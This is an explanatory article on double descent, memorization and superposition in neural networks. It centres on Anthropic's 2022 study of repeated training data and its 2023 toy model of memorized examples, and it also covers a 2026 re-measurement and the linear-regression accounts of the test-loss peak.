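# Double descent, memorization and superposition: Anthropic's 2022 and 2023 studies

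## What double descent and superposition are

Double descent is a pattern in machine learning in which a model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak, and then falls again as the model, its training set or its training time grows. The textbook expectation is that error falls once and then rises. The peak tends to occur where a model has just enough capacity to memorize its training examples. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, studied what a neural network does internally when it memorizes and why its error on new data rises around that point and then falls. They combined double descent with ideas about what networks represent, chiefly superposition, in which a network stores more properties of its input than it has dimensions.

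### Training loss, test loss and memorization

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. Training loss is the average loss on the examples used in training, while test loss is the average on examples held out of training and estimates how the network will do on new data.

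A network that has learned a rule shared by many examples has low training loss and low test loss. A network can also reach a low training loss by memorization, which means storing the answers to particular examples. Memorization often comes with overfitting, where training loss keeps falling while test loss rises because the model has fitted accidental patterns in its training set.

In classical statistics, error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as models get larger. Very small models miss the structure in the data, very large ones fit spurious patterns, and the best model lies somewhere between. Neural networks have never followed this pattern very well. Many have enough parameters to fit completely random labels, yet the larger ones usually do better on new data.

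### The three forms of double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, combined the U-shaped error curve and the modern experience with large models into one curve, which they named "double descent". In one experiment they trained a simple two-layer network, with its first layer fixed, on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and increased the number of adjustable features. Test error followed the familiar U and rose to a peak at 10,000 features, one per training example, where the model could not classify new digits at all. Beyond the peak, error fell below the bottom of the U. They used the term "interpolation threshold" for the point where a model first fits its training data exactly, and found similar curves for fully trained two-layer networks and for random forests, which average many decision trees.

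Belkin and colleagues' explanation is that, past the threshold, many parameter settings give zero training error, and common training methods seem to favor those with small values, which correspond to smoother functions. A larger model has more of these settings, including some that give smoother functions. When Belkin and colleagues fit a curve through ten points, the overall size of the coefficients (rescaled for the number of features) fell from about 695 with 40 features to about 159 with 4,000.

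Double descent was known before it was named. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it back at least to work by the physicist Manfred Opper about three decades earlier. The paper also shows the effect in a simple linear model, as part of an argument that it is neither mysterious nor specific to deep learning.

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended the pattern to modern networks and to two quantities besides model size. They trained image classifiers of increasing width on a dataset in which 15 percent of the labels were wrong, and test error fell, rose and fell again as width increased. They also kept a large network's size fixed and trained it for longer. Test error fell, rose as training error approached zero, and then fell again, so for some networks more training reversed the overfitting that earlier training had caused. In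 medium-sized networks, which could barely fit their data by the end of training, test error fell and then rose without falling again.

In the most surprising form of double descent, adding training data can make a model worse. In a translation task, some models did worse with 18,000 training sentences than with 4,000. Fitting a larger training set takes a larger model, so adding data moves the peak in test error toward larger models. A model that was past the peak can then end up at it.

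To unify the three forms of double descent, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples it can fit with close to zero training error. Widening the network or training it for longer raises this number. They hypothesized that test error can rise when effective model complexity roughly equals the number of examples in the training set. They acknowledged that the hypothesis is informal, since they chose the cutoff for "close to zero" by rule of thumb and could not predict how wide a range around that point would be affected. Wrong labels made all three forms stronger. With correct labels, test error on one image dataset showed a plateau instead of a peak, though another dataset still showed a peak.

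### Why the peak sits where the model can only just fit its data

The mechanism of double descent is fully visible in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs, with one parameter per input. *Double Descent Demystified* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023) kept the number of parameters $P$ fixed and varied the number of training examples $N$, because the effect depends on their ratio.

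When there are more examples than parameters, usually no set of weights fits every example, so least squares minimizes the total squared error. When there are fewer examples than parameters, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly, and gradient descent started from zero converges to the one with the smallest norm. When the two numbers are equal, there is generally exactly one perfect fit, and it is the least-squares solution however large its weights are.

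For example, suppose there are two inputs, and the true rule is that the target equals the first. The right answer for the test input (0, 1) is therefore 0.

- The only training example is (1, 0.1), with a target of 1.1 where the true rule gives 1. The smallest weights that fit it are about (1.09, 0.11), and the prediction for the test input is off by 0.11.
- Add the example (1, 0) with the correct target, 1. Now only the weights (1, 1) fit both examples, and the prediction is off by 1. The second weight has to explain an error of 0.1 using a variation of only 0.1 in the second input.
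- Add (1, −1), again with the correct target. Least squares gives weights of about (1.05, 0.05), and the prediction is off by 0.05.

The error rises roughly ninefold and then collapses, although the two added examples were both flawless.

The general version runs as follows. Let $X$ be the matrix of training inputs, one row per example, and let $E$ be the list of leftover errors that even the best possible linear model would make on the training targets. A standard operation, the singular value decomposition, splits $X$ into perpendicular directions $v_r$, each with a singular value $\sigma_r$ that measures how much the training inputs vary along it. The error on a test input then contains the sum

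$$\sum_r \frac{1}{\sigma_r}\,(x_{\text{test}}\cdot v_r)\,(u_r\cdot E)$$

where $u_r$ is the pattern across the training examples that goes with direction $v_r$. A term in this sum explodes when three things coincide: the training inputs barely vary along some direction, the leftover errors line up with that direction, and the test input extends far along it.

Very small singular values are most likely at $N = P$. The first example shows variation in one direction. The next probably overlaps with it, so only part of its length lies in a new direction. To add much variation in the last direction, the final example would have to point strongly along the one direction that all the others missed, which is unlikely. With fewer examples, the missing directions have exactly zero variation, and the smallest solution gives them no weight. With more examples, variation in the last direction builds up.

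Schaeffer and colleagues tested the account on synthetic data and on three real datasets (California housing, diabetes and life expectancy). They removed each ingredient separately, and the spike disappeared every time. The leftover errors can come from sources other than random noise. *Double Descent Demystified*, a web version of the tutorial on ICLR Blogposts, lists missing inputs and a model of the wrong form. It adds that a model with more parameters than examples has its own additional error, because it has no information about directions absent from the training data. On the life-expectancy data, test error stayed high for such models, so a model can still be poor after its error falls from the peak.

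Nakkiran and colleagues thought similar mechanisms might be at work in deep networks, but described a full understanding as an open question. The linear account concerns weights and directions in the data, and does not identify what a trained network has stored.

### Features, sparsity and superposition

As an input passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in this space. In a classic example from word representations, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

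A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, but in high dimensions it has room for vastly more that are almost perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) showed that small networks use such overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, which the paper calls superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, others that share part of its direction look slightly active too.

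Whether the price is worth paying depends on sparsity, the share of inputs in which a feature is absent. Their toy model compresses a list of features $x$ into a shorter hidden vector $h$ and then tries to rebuild the list:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of the matrix $W$ is the direction for one feature. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and $b$ is an adjustable offset called the bias. Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of differing importance and two hidden dimensions. When the features were dense, the model kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80 percent sparsity, it kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, with their directions forming the corners of a pentagon.

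Neighboring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If all directions have length 1 and one feature is active with value 1, the raw output is 1 for that feature, about 0.31 for each of its two neighbors and about −0.81 for each of the other two. ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, so they cause no error. A negative bias pushes the neighbors' outputs below zero, so ReLU removes them too. The bias also lowers the active feature's output, but slightly longer directions make up for this.

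Removing the interference completely would require a bias of about −0.45, and a feature active at half strength would then be reconstructed as 0.28 instead of 0.5. That may be why the trained models use only what Elhage and colleagues describe as a slight negative bias, which leaves some noise.

The model still makes errors when two neighboring features are active at once, but sparsity makes this rare. If each of the five features is active 5 percent of the time, two or more are active together in only about 2 percent of inputs. If each is active 50 percent of the time, that rises to about 81 percent, and superposition would cause too many errors to be useful.

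Elhage and colleagues also measured how much room a feature has to itself. The *dimensionality* of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is the direction $W_i$ scaled to length 1. A feature with a dimension of its own scores 1, a member of an opposite pair scores 1/2, and a corner of a regular pentagon scores 2/5.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes it as very unclear how much of its results carry over to real networks. The paper also assumes unlimited data, so the model had no fixed set of examples to memorize.

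### Induction heads and scaling laws

In a language model, the opposite of memorization is copying from the text at hand. The model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it finds the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of "sat", then of "on", and so on through the sentence.

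*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the mechanism as two heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the token before it, so "sat" carries the mark "after cat". The later head searches for a mark that matches the current token and copies the token that carries it.

The procedure works even on sequences of random tokens that the model has never encountered, so it is a general rule rather than a stored table of phrases, and damage to it is a sign that a model has lost some ability to generalize. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most of a language model's ability to use its context, with strong causal evidence in small models and mostly correlational evidence in large ones. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds causal evidence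 from larger models, though only on an artificial task. Switching off the induction heads in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their prediction of synthetic sequences to chance, while a 3-billion-parameter model kept a little of its ability. Switching off an equal number of other heads made little difference.

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as a model, its dataset or its computing budget grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that the test loss of language models follows a power law in each of these when the other two are not the bottleneck. A common form is $L = L_\infty + aC^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is the quantity that grows, $L_\infty$ is the floor on the loss, and $a$ and $\alpha$ are constants. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, a tenfold increase in $C$ would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

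On logarithmic axes, the loss above the floor is close to a straight line. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that this line is an empirical fit over a limited range. No theorem guarantees it, but it is still useful for measuring the harm when something goes wrong in training. The model's loss then lies above the line, and one can read off how much smaller a healthy model with the same loss would be.

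Double descent generally does not show up in these scaling studies. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary training practices hide it, such as early stopping, which ends training before test loss can rise. Researchers would probably have to induce double descent deliberately to observe it in a language model.

### The two Anthropic studies

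In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (May 2022), Hernandez, Brown and colleagues trained language models on text that was mostly unique, apart from a small repeated subset, and varied how many times each document in that subset appeared. They could keep repeated text at 10 percent of training by showing 1 percent of the text 10 times or 0.01 percent 1,000 times. An intermediate number of repeats did the most damage, and copying suffered more than overall test loss.

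In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (January 5, 2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues went back to the toy model and dropped the assumption of unlimited data. They guessed that a network might memorize text in superposition, because giving every memorized passage its own neuron would be very wasteful. Passages are ideally suited to superposition because two of them never occur at the same moment, so they cannot interfere. They varied the number of training examples and found that the toy model stored individual examples when there were few and general features when there were many, with a bump in test loss in between.

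## Repeated text in language models: the 2022 study and its 2026 re-measurement

Large text datasets contain many duplicates, partly because filters miss them and partly because developers repeat good sources such as Wikipedia on purpose. To measure the harm from repetition, Hernandez and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 100 billion tokens each. In the main runs, 10 percent of those tokens came from a small pool of repeated text, drawn at random from the same dataset as the rest. They also varied how many times the pool was repeated and its share of the tokens, which ran from 1 to 90 percent. The test text contained nothing from the pool.

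### Where the damage peaks

A model with 800 million parameters did worst when the pool of repeated text held 100 million tokens, or 0.1 percent of the training budget, and each document appeared about 100 times. Its test loss rose nearly to that of a 340-million-parameter model trained without repeats. (The abstract gives 400 million, half the larger model's size.) Hernandez and colleagues note that leaving out the repeated tenth of the training data would have done much less harm.

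At higher repeat counts, the damage was worst in smaller models. With 1,220 repeats, models of 10 to 100 million parameters performed only as well as models 0.55 times their size trained without repeated text, while a model with a billion parameters performed as well as one 0.8 times its size. With 122 repeats, loss followed the usual scaling law up to about 100 million parameters and then departed from it, and the damage was worst at around a billion.

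Double descent also appeared within single training runs. When 90 percent of the training data was text repeated between 100 and 10,000 times, test loss fell, rose and fell again during training. When the repeated share was 50 percent, the rise flattened into a long plateau. Both the rise and the plateau occurred as the loss on the repeated text approached zero, as expected from earlier work on double descent. Developers can therefore monitor that loss for warning that test loss may soon rise or stall.

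### Why memorizing a small pool pays

Hernandez and colleagues explain the damage with some rough arithmetic. An 800-million-parameter model typically has a loss of about 2.0 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), a 400-million-parameter model has about 2.2, and fully memorized text has 0. Suppose that memorizing the pool takes up so much of the larger model that it does as badly on all other text as the smaller one. Its average training loss is then

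$$0.9 \times 2.2 + 0.1 \times 0 = 1.98$$

which is slightly below the 2.0 it would have without memorizing anything. Training minimizes this average, so it favors memorization even though loss on new text rises by 0.2.

The margin is thin on these numbers, since giving up half the model's effective size is worthwhile only if the pool makes up more than about 9 percent of training. At a share of 3 percent, memorization is worthwhile only while the loss on other text stays below about 2.06. Hernandez and colleagues measured at most a 1.15-fold cut in effective model size at that share, or roughly 0.04 nats on the same scale, which is within this limit.

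The size of the repeated pool may explain why the damage depends on the repeat count, which the arithmetic does not. If 5 percent of the data appears twice, the pool holds 5 billion tokens, which may be too many for the model to memorize, and two exposures may be too few anyway. If 0.01 percent appears 1,000 times, the pool holds only 10 million tokens, and the model can memorize them with little of its capacity. At repeat counts between these, the pool is small enough for the model to memorize but large enough to use much of its capacity. This remained a hypothesis because Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how much of a model's capacity the memorized text used.

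### The range of harmful repeat counts

For each model size $N$, Hernandez and colleagues estimated the repeat counts $E$ on either side of the peak at which the damage was half its maximum. Both edges of this range followed a power law,

$$E = kN^{\alpha}$$

with $k = 4.2\times10^6$ for the lower edge and $5.1\times10^7$ for the upper. The paper's table prints $\alpha$ as 56 and 50. These are evidently misprints for −0.56 and −0.50, because the range moves toward fewer repeats as models grow. With the negative exponents, the range for 800 million parameters is about 43 to 1,800 repeats. For 175 billion parameters, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, it is about 2 to 120, which matches the paper's warning that showing text just twice could noticeably harm models of that size.

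That warning rests on a long extrapolation. A budget of 100 billion tokens gives a 175-billion-parameter model less than 0.6 tokens per parameter, far below normal practice. Hernandez and colleagues list the fixed budget first among their limitations. They trained their models before DeepMind's Chinchilla study established that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of computing power. By that standard, their 800-million-parameter model needed only 16 billion of its 100 billion tokens.

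The fits were also noisy, and a clean trend emerged only after averaging over several repeated shares. Hernandez and colleagues measured loss, not performance on practical tasks. They did not study early stopping, weight decay or other regularization (methods that discourage overfitting), so the edges of the range could move in a different setup.

### Damage to copying and induction heads

Hernandez and colleagues tested copying on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted 11 times in a row. A model that copies well should predict the later copies easily. When 3 percent of the training data was repeated, at the most damaging number of repeats, the effective size of several models fell by a factor of 3 on this test, compared with at most 1.15 on ordinary text. In two-layer models trained with 50 percent repeated data, loss at the peak did not fall from one copy to the next. It did not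 fall with a 125-character passage either, so the length of the original 1,463-character passage was not the problem.

They then looked for damage to induction heads. The prefix-matching score measures the first half of an induction head's job, namely how strongly attention heads focus on the right earlier token in repeated random sequences. At 3 percent repeated data, this score also fell by more than test loss did, though the paper is inconsistent about how much:

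- The summary gives an average cut in effective model size of 32 percent.
- A figure caption gives a factor of 1.47, which is the same result in another form, since 1/1.47 is 0.68.
- The main text gives a factor of 2.

All of these are worse than 1.15. At higher shares of repeated text, copying always suffered more than test loss, but the induction-head score did not always do so. The damage to induction heads therefore only partly tracks the damage to copying.

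Repeated training data damaged even copying that does not depend on induction heads. In the *Harry Potter* paragraph, a one-layer model trained without repeated data gave the ending "ters" a probability above 97 percent after "Pot" in the last three appearances of "Potters". A one-layer model trained with 10 percent repeated data gave it less than 4 percent. An induction head needs two layers, so neither model had one. One-layer models copy by a cruder rule, in which an earlier "Pot" makes a few fixed endings more likely after the next "Pot".

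In two-layer models, which do have induction heads, the pattern was less regular, and the model trained on repeated data sometimes did slightly better on names. But it failed badly on "unDursleyish", where the model has to reuse a familiar name inside a new word. It gave the token "ley" a probability of 0.4 percent, compared with 68 percent for the model trained without repeated data.

To look for the cause inside the network, Hernandez and colleagues used logit attribution, which measures how much each head directly adds to a prediction. They found slight signs that the induction head had weakened and that other heads were interfering with it, but no clear evidence of either. Their suggestion that a cruder copying head had replaced the induction head in one two-layer model is therefore a conjecture.

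Some of the harm remained after further training. A model first trained on heavily repeated data and then fine-tuned on Python code without repeats did worse than a model trained on Python from scratch. The gap was equivalent to a 1.6-fold cut in effective model size. The paper gives the share of repeated data for this result as 50 percent in one place and 90 percent in another. Either way, most of the damage was gone, since the cut before fine-tuning was 10-fold at 50 percent and 73-fold at 90 percent. The model also soon forgot the repeated text, even though some of the damage remained.

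### The 2026 re-measurement

In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment, increasing the number of training tokens with model size. Their models had 34 to 344 million parameters. The standard runs used 20 tokens per parameter, and other runs were between a quarter and four times as long. The repeated share stayed at 10 percent, and the repeat count went as high as 20,000.

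The peak was still there. At the worst repeat count, test loss was between 1.0 and 4.2 percent above the level without repeats, with a median of 3.1 percent. This looks minor, but loss falls so slowly with computing power that a small increase is expensive. From their runs without repeats, Chudnovsky and colleagues obtained the scaling law

$$L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647\times10^{5}\,C^{-0.317}$$

where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations in training. For the 344-million-parameter model, this gives a loss of about 2.93 with the full budget and 3.01 with 67 percent of it. A rise of less than 3 percent is thus equivalent to wasting a third of the computation, which is their estimate for this model at its worst repeat count. The waste was 19 percent for the smallest model and tended to grow with size.

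These percentages are approximate, because each setting was run only once and the scaling law is based on six runs. The damage also seems milder than in 2022. If a model and its dataset shrink together, two-thirds of the computation is enough to train a model about 0.8 times as large, whereas the worst case in 2022 was equivalent to halving the model's size. But the comparison is loose, because the 2022 model was more than twice as large and had a very different budget.

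The worst repeat count fell from about 1,400 for the smallest model to about 155 for the largest, and longer training hardly changed it. Chudnovsky and colleagues summarize the trend as

$$R^{\text{peak}} = 2.31\times10^{10}\,N^{-0.96}$$

For 800 million parameters, the formula gives about 66 repeats, not far from the 100 or so in the earlier study. It breaks down for very large models, giving a single showing at about 62 billion parameters and less than one beyond that, which is impossible. This happens because the most harmful pool grows roughly as $N^{1.84}$, while a tenth of the training tokens grows in proportion to $N$, so the pool eventually becomes larger than that tenth. At that scale, Chudnovsky and colleagues take the formula only as a sign that the capacity to memorize grows faster than the training budget.

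The 2026 exponent is much steeper than the −0.50 and −0.56 found in 2022. Part of the gap may come from the 2026 parameter counts, which include the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. These tables account for about 86 percent of the smallest model's parameters and 51 percent of the largest's. Without them, model sizes span a 34-fold range instead of a 10-fold one, and the same fall in the worst repeat count gives an exponent of about −0.6.

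### The same peak without attention

Chudnovsky and colleagues also reproduced the peak in linear regression. In their setup, the target depends on many inputs, but the learner observes only $m$ of them, so the rest act as noise. The training set contains $n$ examples that appear once and $d$ examples that appear $r$ times each. The noise tends to average out over many different examples, but all copies of one example carry the same noise, and least squares fits them as if they were independent.

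The expected test error is

$$\lVert\beta_{\text{out}}\rVert^2\left[1+\operatorname{tr}\!\left(B^{-1}(C_u+r^2C_d)B^{-1}\right)\right],\qquad B=C_u+rC_d$$

Here $\beta_{\text{out}}$ holds the weights of the unobserved inputs, and the matrices $C_u$ and $C_d$ describe how the observed inputs vary across the unique and the repeated examples. If every copy had fresh noise, the formula would contain $r$ instead of $r^2$, so the extra factor of $r$ comes from duplicating the same noise in every copy.

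The peak is easiest to see in an extreme case, where there is plenty of unique data but the pool is repeated so often that it outweighs that data. Least squares then fits the repeated examples as closely as it can. The second term in the brackets becomes roughly $d/(m-d-1)$ for pools smaller than $m$, and $m/(d-m-1)$ for larger ones. With $m = 100$ observed inputs, the term is about 0.11 for a pool of 10 examples, 10 for a pool of 90, and 0.25 for a pool of 500. This is the familiar peak of linear regression, except that only the repeated examples count toward it.

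In Chudnovsky and colleagues' simulations, the most harmful pool size increased with $m$, much as it increased with model size in the language models. When the repeated share was 10 percent, efficiency fell sharply at intermediate repeat counts and partly recovered at extreme ones.

The linear regression has a peak in test loss but no induction heads, so damage to induction heads cannot be necessary for the peak. In language models, that damage may be a consequence of memorization rather than the reason test loss rises. However, the regression cannot explain why copying suffers more than other abilities. Chudnovsky and colleagues, who call the regression an explanatory toy model, did not measure copying in their language models.

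Repetition can also help induction heads form. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and Lampinen (2025) found that it can greatly speed up the emergence of sparse attention, in which a head concentrates on a few tokens. Their account covers the induction head that solves a simple recall task. The damage in the 2022 study probably came more from how much text the models were memorizing than from repetition itself.

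### Repeating the whole corpus

Repeating a whole corpus several times harms a model much less than repeating a small part of it a hundred times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that training for up to about four epochs, or full passes through the data, is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text. In its formula, each further pass adds less than the one before, and four epochs count as about 3.7 epochs of fresh data. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, showed that the number of epochs that are nearly as good as new text rises with the size of the dataset.

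Under the 2023 formula, extra passes can become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, trained models of up to a billion parameters for up to 16 epochs and found that loss eventually rises. They added a penalty to the usual scaling law, which in its simplest form is

$$P \cdot R_D \cdot \frac{N}{U_D}$$

where $R_D$ is the number of epochs after the first, $U_D$ is the number of unique tokens and $P$ is a constant. Larger models and smaller datasets both make repetition more costly. Past a certain computing budget, the law therefore favors a larger model with fewer epochs. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, a model with 2.2 billion parameters and 3 epochs beat one with 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, the choice that the 2023 formula recommended for the same budget.

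Lovelace and colleagues also tested weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cut $P$ by about 70 percent, but made models worse when no data was repeated. Regularization was one of the gaps in the 2022 study, and this result suggests regularization could also reduce the damage from repeating a small pool of data. The evidence is indirect, because Lovelace and colleagues repeated whole datasets and their law does not cover double descent.

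*What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) connects the two kinds of repetition through a quantity $z$, the number of extra showings multiplied by the number of parameters per unique token. Four epochs at 20 training tokens per parameter give a $z$ of about 0.6, and the loss is barely higher than with fresh data. For the pool that most harmed the 800-million-parameter model in 2022, $z$ is about 790. The value of $z$ also explains why, with one billion unique tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion.

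*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that texts with the same meaning, such as translations, act more like exact duplicates as models become more capable. Counting only exact copies may therefore underestimate the effective repetition in a larger model's training data.

However, $z$ explains the rise in damage but not the recovery at very high repeat counts. When 10 million tokens are shown 1,000 times, $z$ is about a hundred times larger than at the 2022 peak, yet the damage is smaller. Chai and Xiong tested small pools only up to 32 repeats, and they acknowledge that the damage peaks and then declines at much higher counts.

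## The January 2023 toy model: from storing examples to storing features

Hernandez and colleagues inferred from test loss that memorized text was using up their models' capacity, but they did not observe the stored text. Henighan and colleagues looked for stored examples in a network small enough to plot. They noted that researchers had little mechanistic understanding of overfitting, although earlier work had hinted at a link between overfitting and how interpretable a network's features are.

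The obvious way for a network to memorize text is a lookup table, in which a separate neuron detects each passage and triggers its continuation. A layer of 10,000 neurons could then hold 10,000 passages and nothing else. Superposition would let passages share neurons, because only one passage applies at a time, so the layer could hold more.

Henighan and colleagues therefore expected networks to store memorized examples as overlapping directions. A data-point feature is a direction that represents one training example, while a generalizing feature represents a property that many examples share.

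### The setup

Henighan and colleagues used the same model as Elhage and colleagues, with $h = Wx$ and $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^TWx + b)$. Their main change was to train it on a fixed set of $T$ examples instead of an endless supply. The model compresses 10,000 equally important features into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. Each feature is zero with probability 0.999 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so an example has about 10 active features. Each example is then scaled to length 1, which makes memorization easier.

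They chose these settings to produce an extreme version of the effect. Two hidden dimensions are easy to draw, and high sparsity keeps the examples distinct. Any two examples have about a 99 percent chance of sharing no active feature.

Training took 50,000 steps, each on the full training set, with a weight decay of 0.01. Models with two hidden dimensions are hard to train, so in some experiments Henighan and colleagues trained several and kept the one with the lowest training loss. Even then, some models ended up with their examples on two circles of different sizes instead of one. According to the paper's note on contributions, the behavior appeared only after careful tuning. The experiment is therefore better evidence that networks can store examples this way than that they usually do.

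### How two dimensions can hold many examples

The model can reproduce any number of training examples exactly, as long as no two share an active feature and the arithmetic is precise enough. This follows from the model's definition. Let $X_j$ be the $j$-th training example and $h_j$ the hidden vector chosen for it, and set the weights to

$$W = \sum_j h_j X_j^T$$

Because the examples have length 1 and no features in common, $WX_i = h_i$, so each example lands on its own hidden vector.

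Suppose the input is example $i$. A feature that belongs to example $j$, with the value $X_{jk}$ there, has the raw output $X_{jk}(h_j\cdot h_i)$. If all hidden vectors have the same length $|h|$, a suitable bias for this feature is $-X_{jk}(|h|^2-1)$. When $j = i$, the output is then exactly $X_{ik}$, the correct value. When $j$ is a different example, the output should be zero, which requires $h_j\cdot h_i \le |h|^2 - 1$.

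If the hidden vectors form a regular polygon with $T$ corners, neighboring corners are the hardest to keep apart. Their directions differ by an angle of $2\pi/T$, so the requirement becomes

$$|h|^2 \ge \frac{1}{1-\cos(2\pi/T)}$$

The smallest vectors that work make the two sides equal. With five examples, $|h|^2$ is then 1.45. A feature with a value of 0.3 in the input example has a raw output of 0.434, which its bias of −0.134 reduces to 0.3. A feature with the same value in a neighboring example has a raw output of 0.134, which its bias cancels.

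The geometry is the same as in the pentagon of ordinary features. A bias strong enough to remove all interference distorts an ordinary feature when it is only partly active, but it doesn't distort a training example, which always appears at full strength.

The derivation also explains why the examples lie around the edge of a shape instead of filling the plane. For the model to reproduce one example and no other, a straight line must separate that example's hidden vector from all the others, which is impossible if the vector lies in the middle of them.

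| Examples, $T$ | Angle between neighbors | Smallest $\lvert h\rvert^2$ | Smallest $\lvert h\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 72° | 1.45 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 36° | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 12° | 46 | 6.8 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 507 | 23 |
| 1,000 | 0.36° | 50,700 | 225 |

For large $T$, the required length grows in proportion to the number of examples. The arithmetic must also become more precise, because the bias has to separate raw outputs whose relative difference shrinks. With 1,000 examples, matching features of neighboring examples differ by about one part in 50,000. Consistent with this, Marius Hobbhahn's *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent* reports that the model could store a practically unlimited number of inputs when each was a single active feature, so that no two different inputs overlapped. Only the training procedure and numerical precision set a limit.

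In the trained models, the hidden vectors grew longer as the training set grew, but only up to about 30 examples. Models whose polygons had many more corners therefore probably stored their training sets imperfectly.

The training schedule may explain why growth stopped there. The optimizer, AdamW, moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, and the learning rates in this schedule add up to about 25, so a parameter can move only about that far in total. With 30 examples, the exact solution already needs biases of around −22 for the strongest features. Shared features are another obstacle, since about 4 of the 435 pairs of examples have one in common.

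The derivation also predicts that the biases should become larger than the weights at about seven examples, since the overall size of $W$ is $|h|\sqrt{T}$ and that of $b$ is $(|h|^2-1)\sqrt{T}$ for five or more examples. In line with this, Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose comments appear with the paper, observed that the biases started out smaller than the weights and became larger as the dataset grew. They were smaller again once the model had learned generalizing features.

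### Three regimes

To follow the change from storing examples to storing features, Henighan and colleagues extended the dimensionality measure from features to training examples:

$$D_{X_i} = \frac{\lVert h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat h_i\cdot h_j)^2}$$

Here $\hat h_i$ is the hidden vector $h_i$ scaled to length 1. On a regular polygon, each term in the sum is $|h|^2$ times the squared cosine of an angle. The squared cosines average 1/2 over evenly spaced corners, so the sum is $|h|^2\,T/2$ and each example's dimensionality is $2/T$, an equal share of the two dimensions.

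In models trained on small datasets, the measured dimensionalities of the training examples followed $2/T$, and their hidden vectors formed polygons. The features in the same models looked scattered and disordered. In the exact solution, a feature points in the same direction as the example it occurred in. Its dimensionality is $2/T$ multiplied by its share of that example's squared length, and this share averages about a tenth.

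Learning the underlying features helps the model little when the training set is small. With 30 examples, about 97 percent of the 10,000 features never appear, and nearly all the others appear only once. Thirty data-point features, one for each example, describe such a dataset completely.

In models trained on large datasets, five features had high dimensionality and formed a pentagon, as features do when data is unlimited. The models largely ignored the other 9,995. Most examples contained no more than one of the five, so the hidden vectors also formed a pentagon, apart from a few outliers from examples with two or more.

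The five features scored noticeably below the 2/5 expected for a pentagon. Henighan and colleagues attributed this to the combined effect of the ignored features, each of which still had a short vector. For example, if each of these vectors were 1 percent as long as the main five, the score would fall from 0.40 to about 0.33.

Later theory helps explain why the model keeps so few features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) studies the same kind of model with unlimited data and 10,000 features. Representing a feature causes interference, which grows with the number of active features and shrinks as hidden dimensions are added. Leaving the feature out adds a fixed amount to the loss. In narrow models, some features therefore get vectors of normal length while the vectors for the rest shrink to almost nothing, even when all features are equally common and important.

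The width at which a model begins to represent every feature grows roughly as $E\log(n/E)$, where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the average number active at once. With 10,000 features and an average of 10 active, this is about 70 dimensions, up to a constant factor. The theory assumes many dimensions, so it is only a rough guide to a two-dimensional model, but two dimensions are clearly far too few to represent every feature.

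Between the small and large datasets, Henighan and colleagues found messy arrangements that they could not interpret. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* later traced these to optimization failure. Jermyn read the paper's results as showing that this middle regime began at about 700 examples and ended at about 5,000. A given feature is active in an average of 0.7 training examples at the smaller size and 5 at the larger.

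### The bump in test loss

Test loss rose in the middle regime and then fell, as it does in double descent when the dataset grows. Some random training sets are easier to memorize than others, so Henighan and colleagues trained models on four different datasets of each size and averaged the results. The rise and fall in test loss was still clear in the averages.

According to Jermyn, test loss in the paper peaked at only about 1.01. Every example has length 1, so a model that outputs only zeros has a loss of exactly 1, slightly better than models in the middle regime did on new examples.

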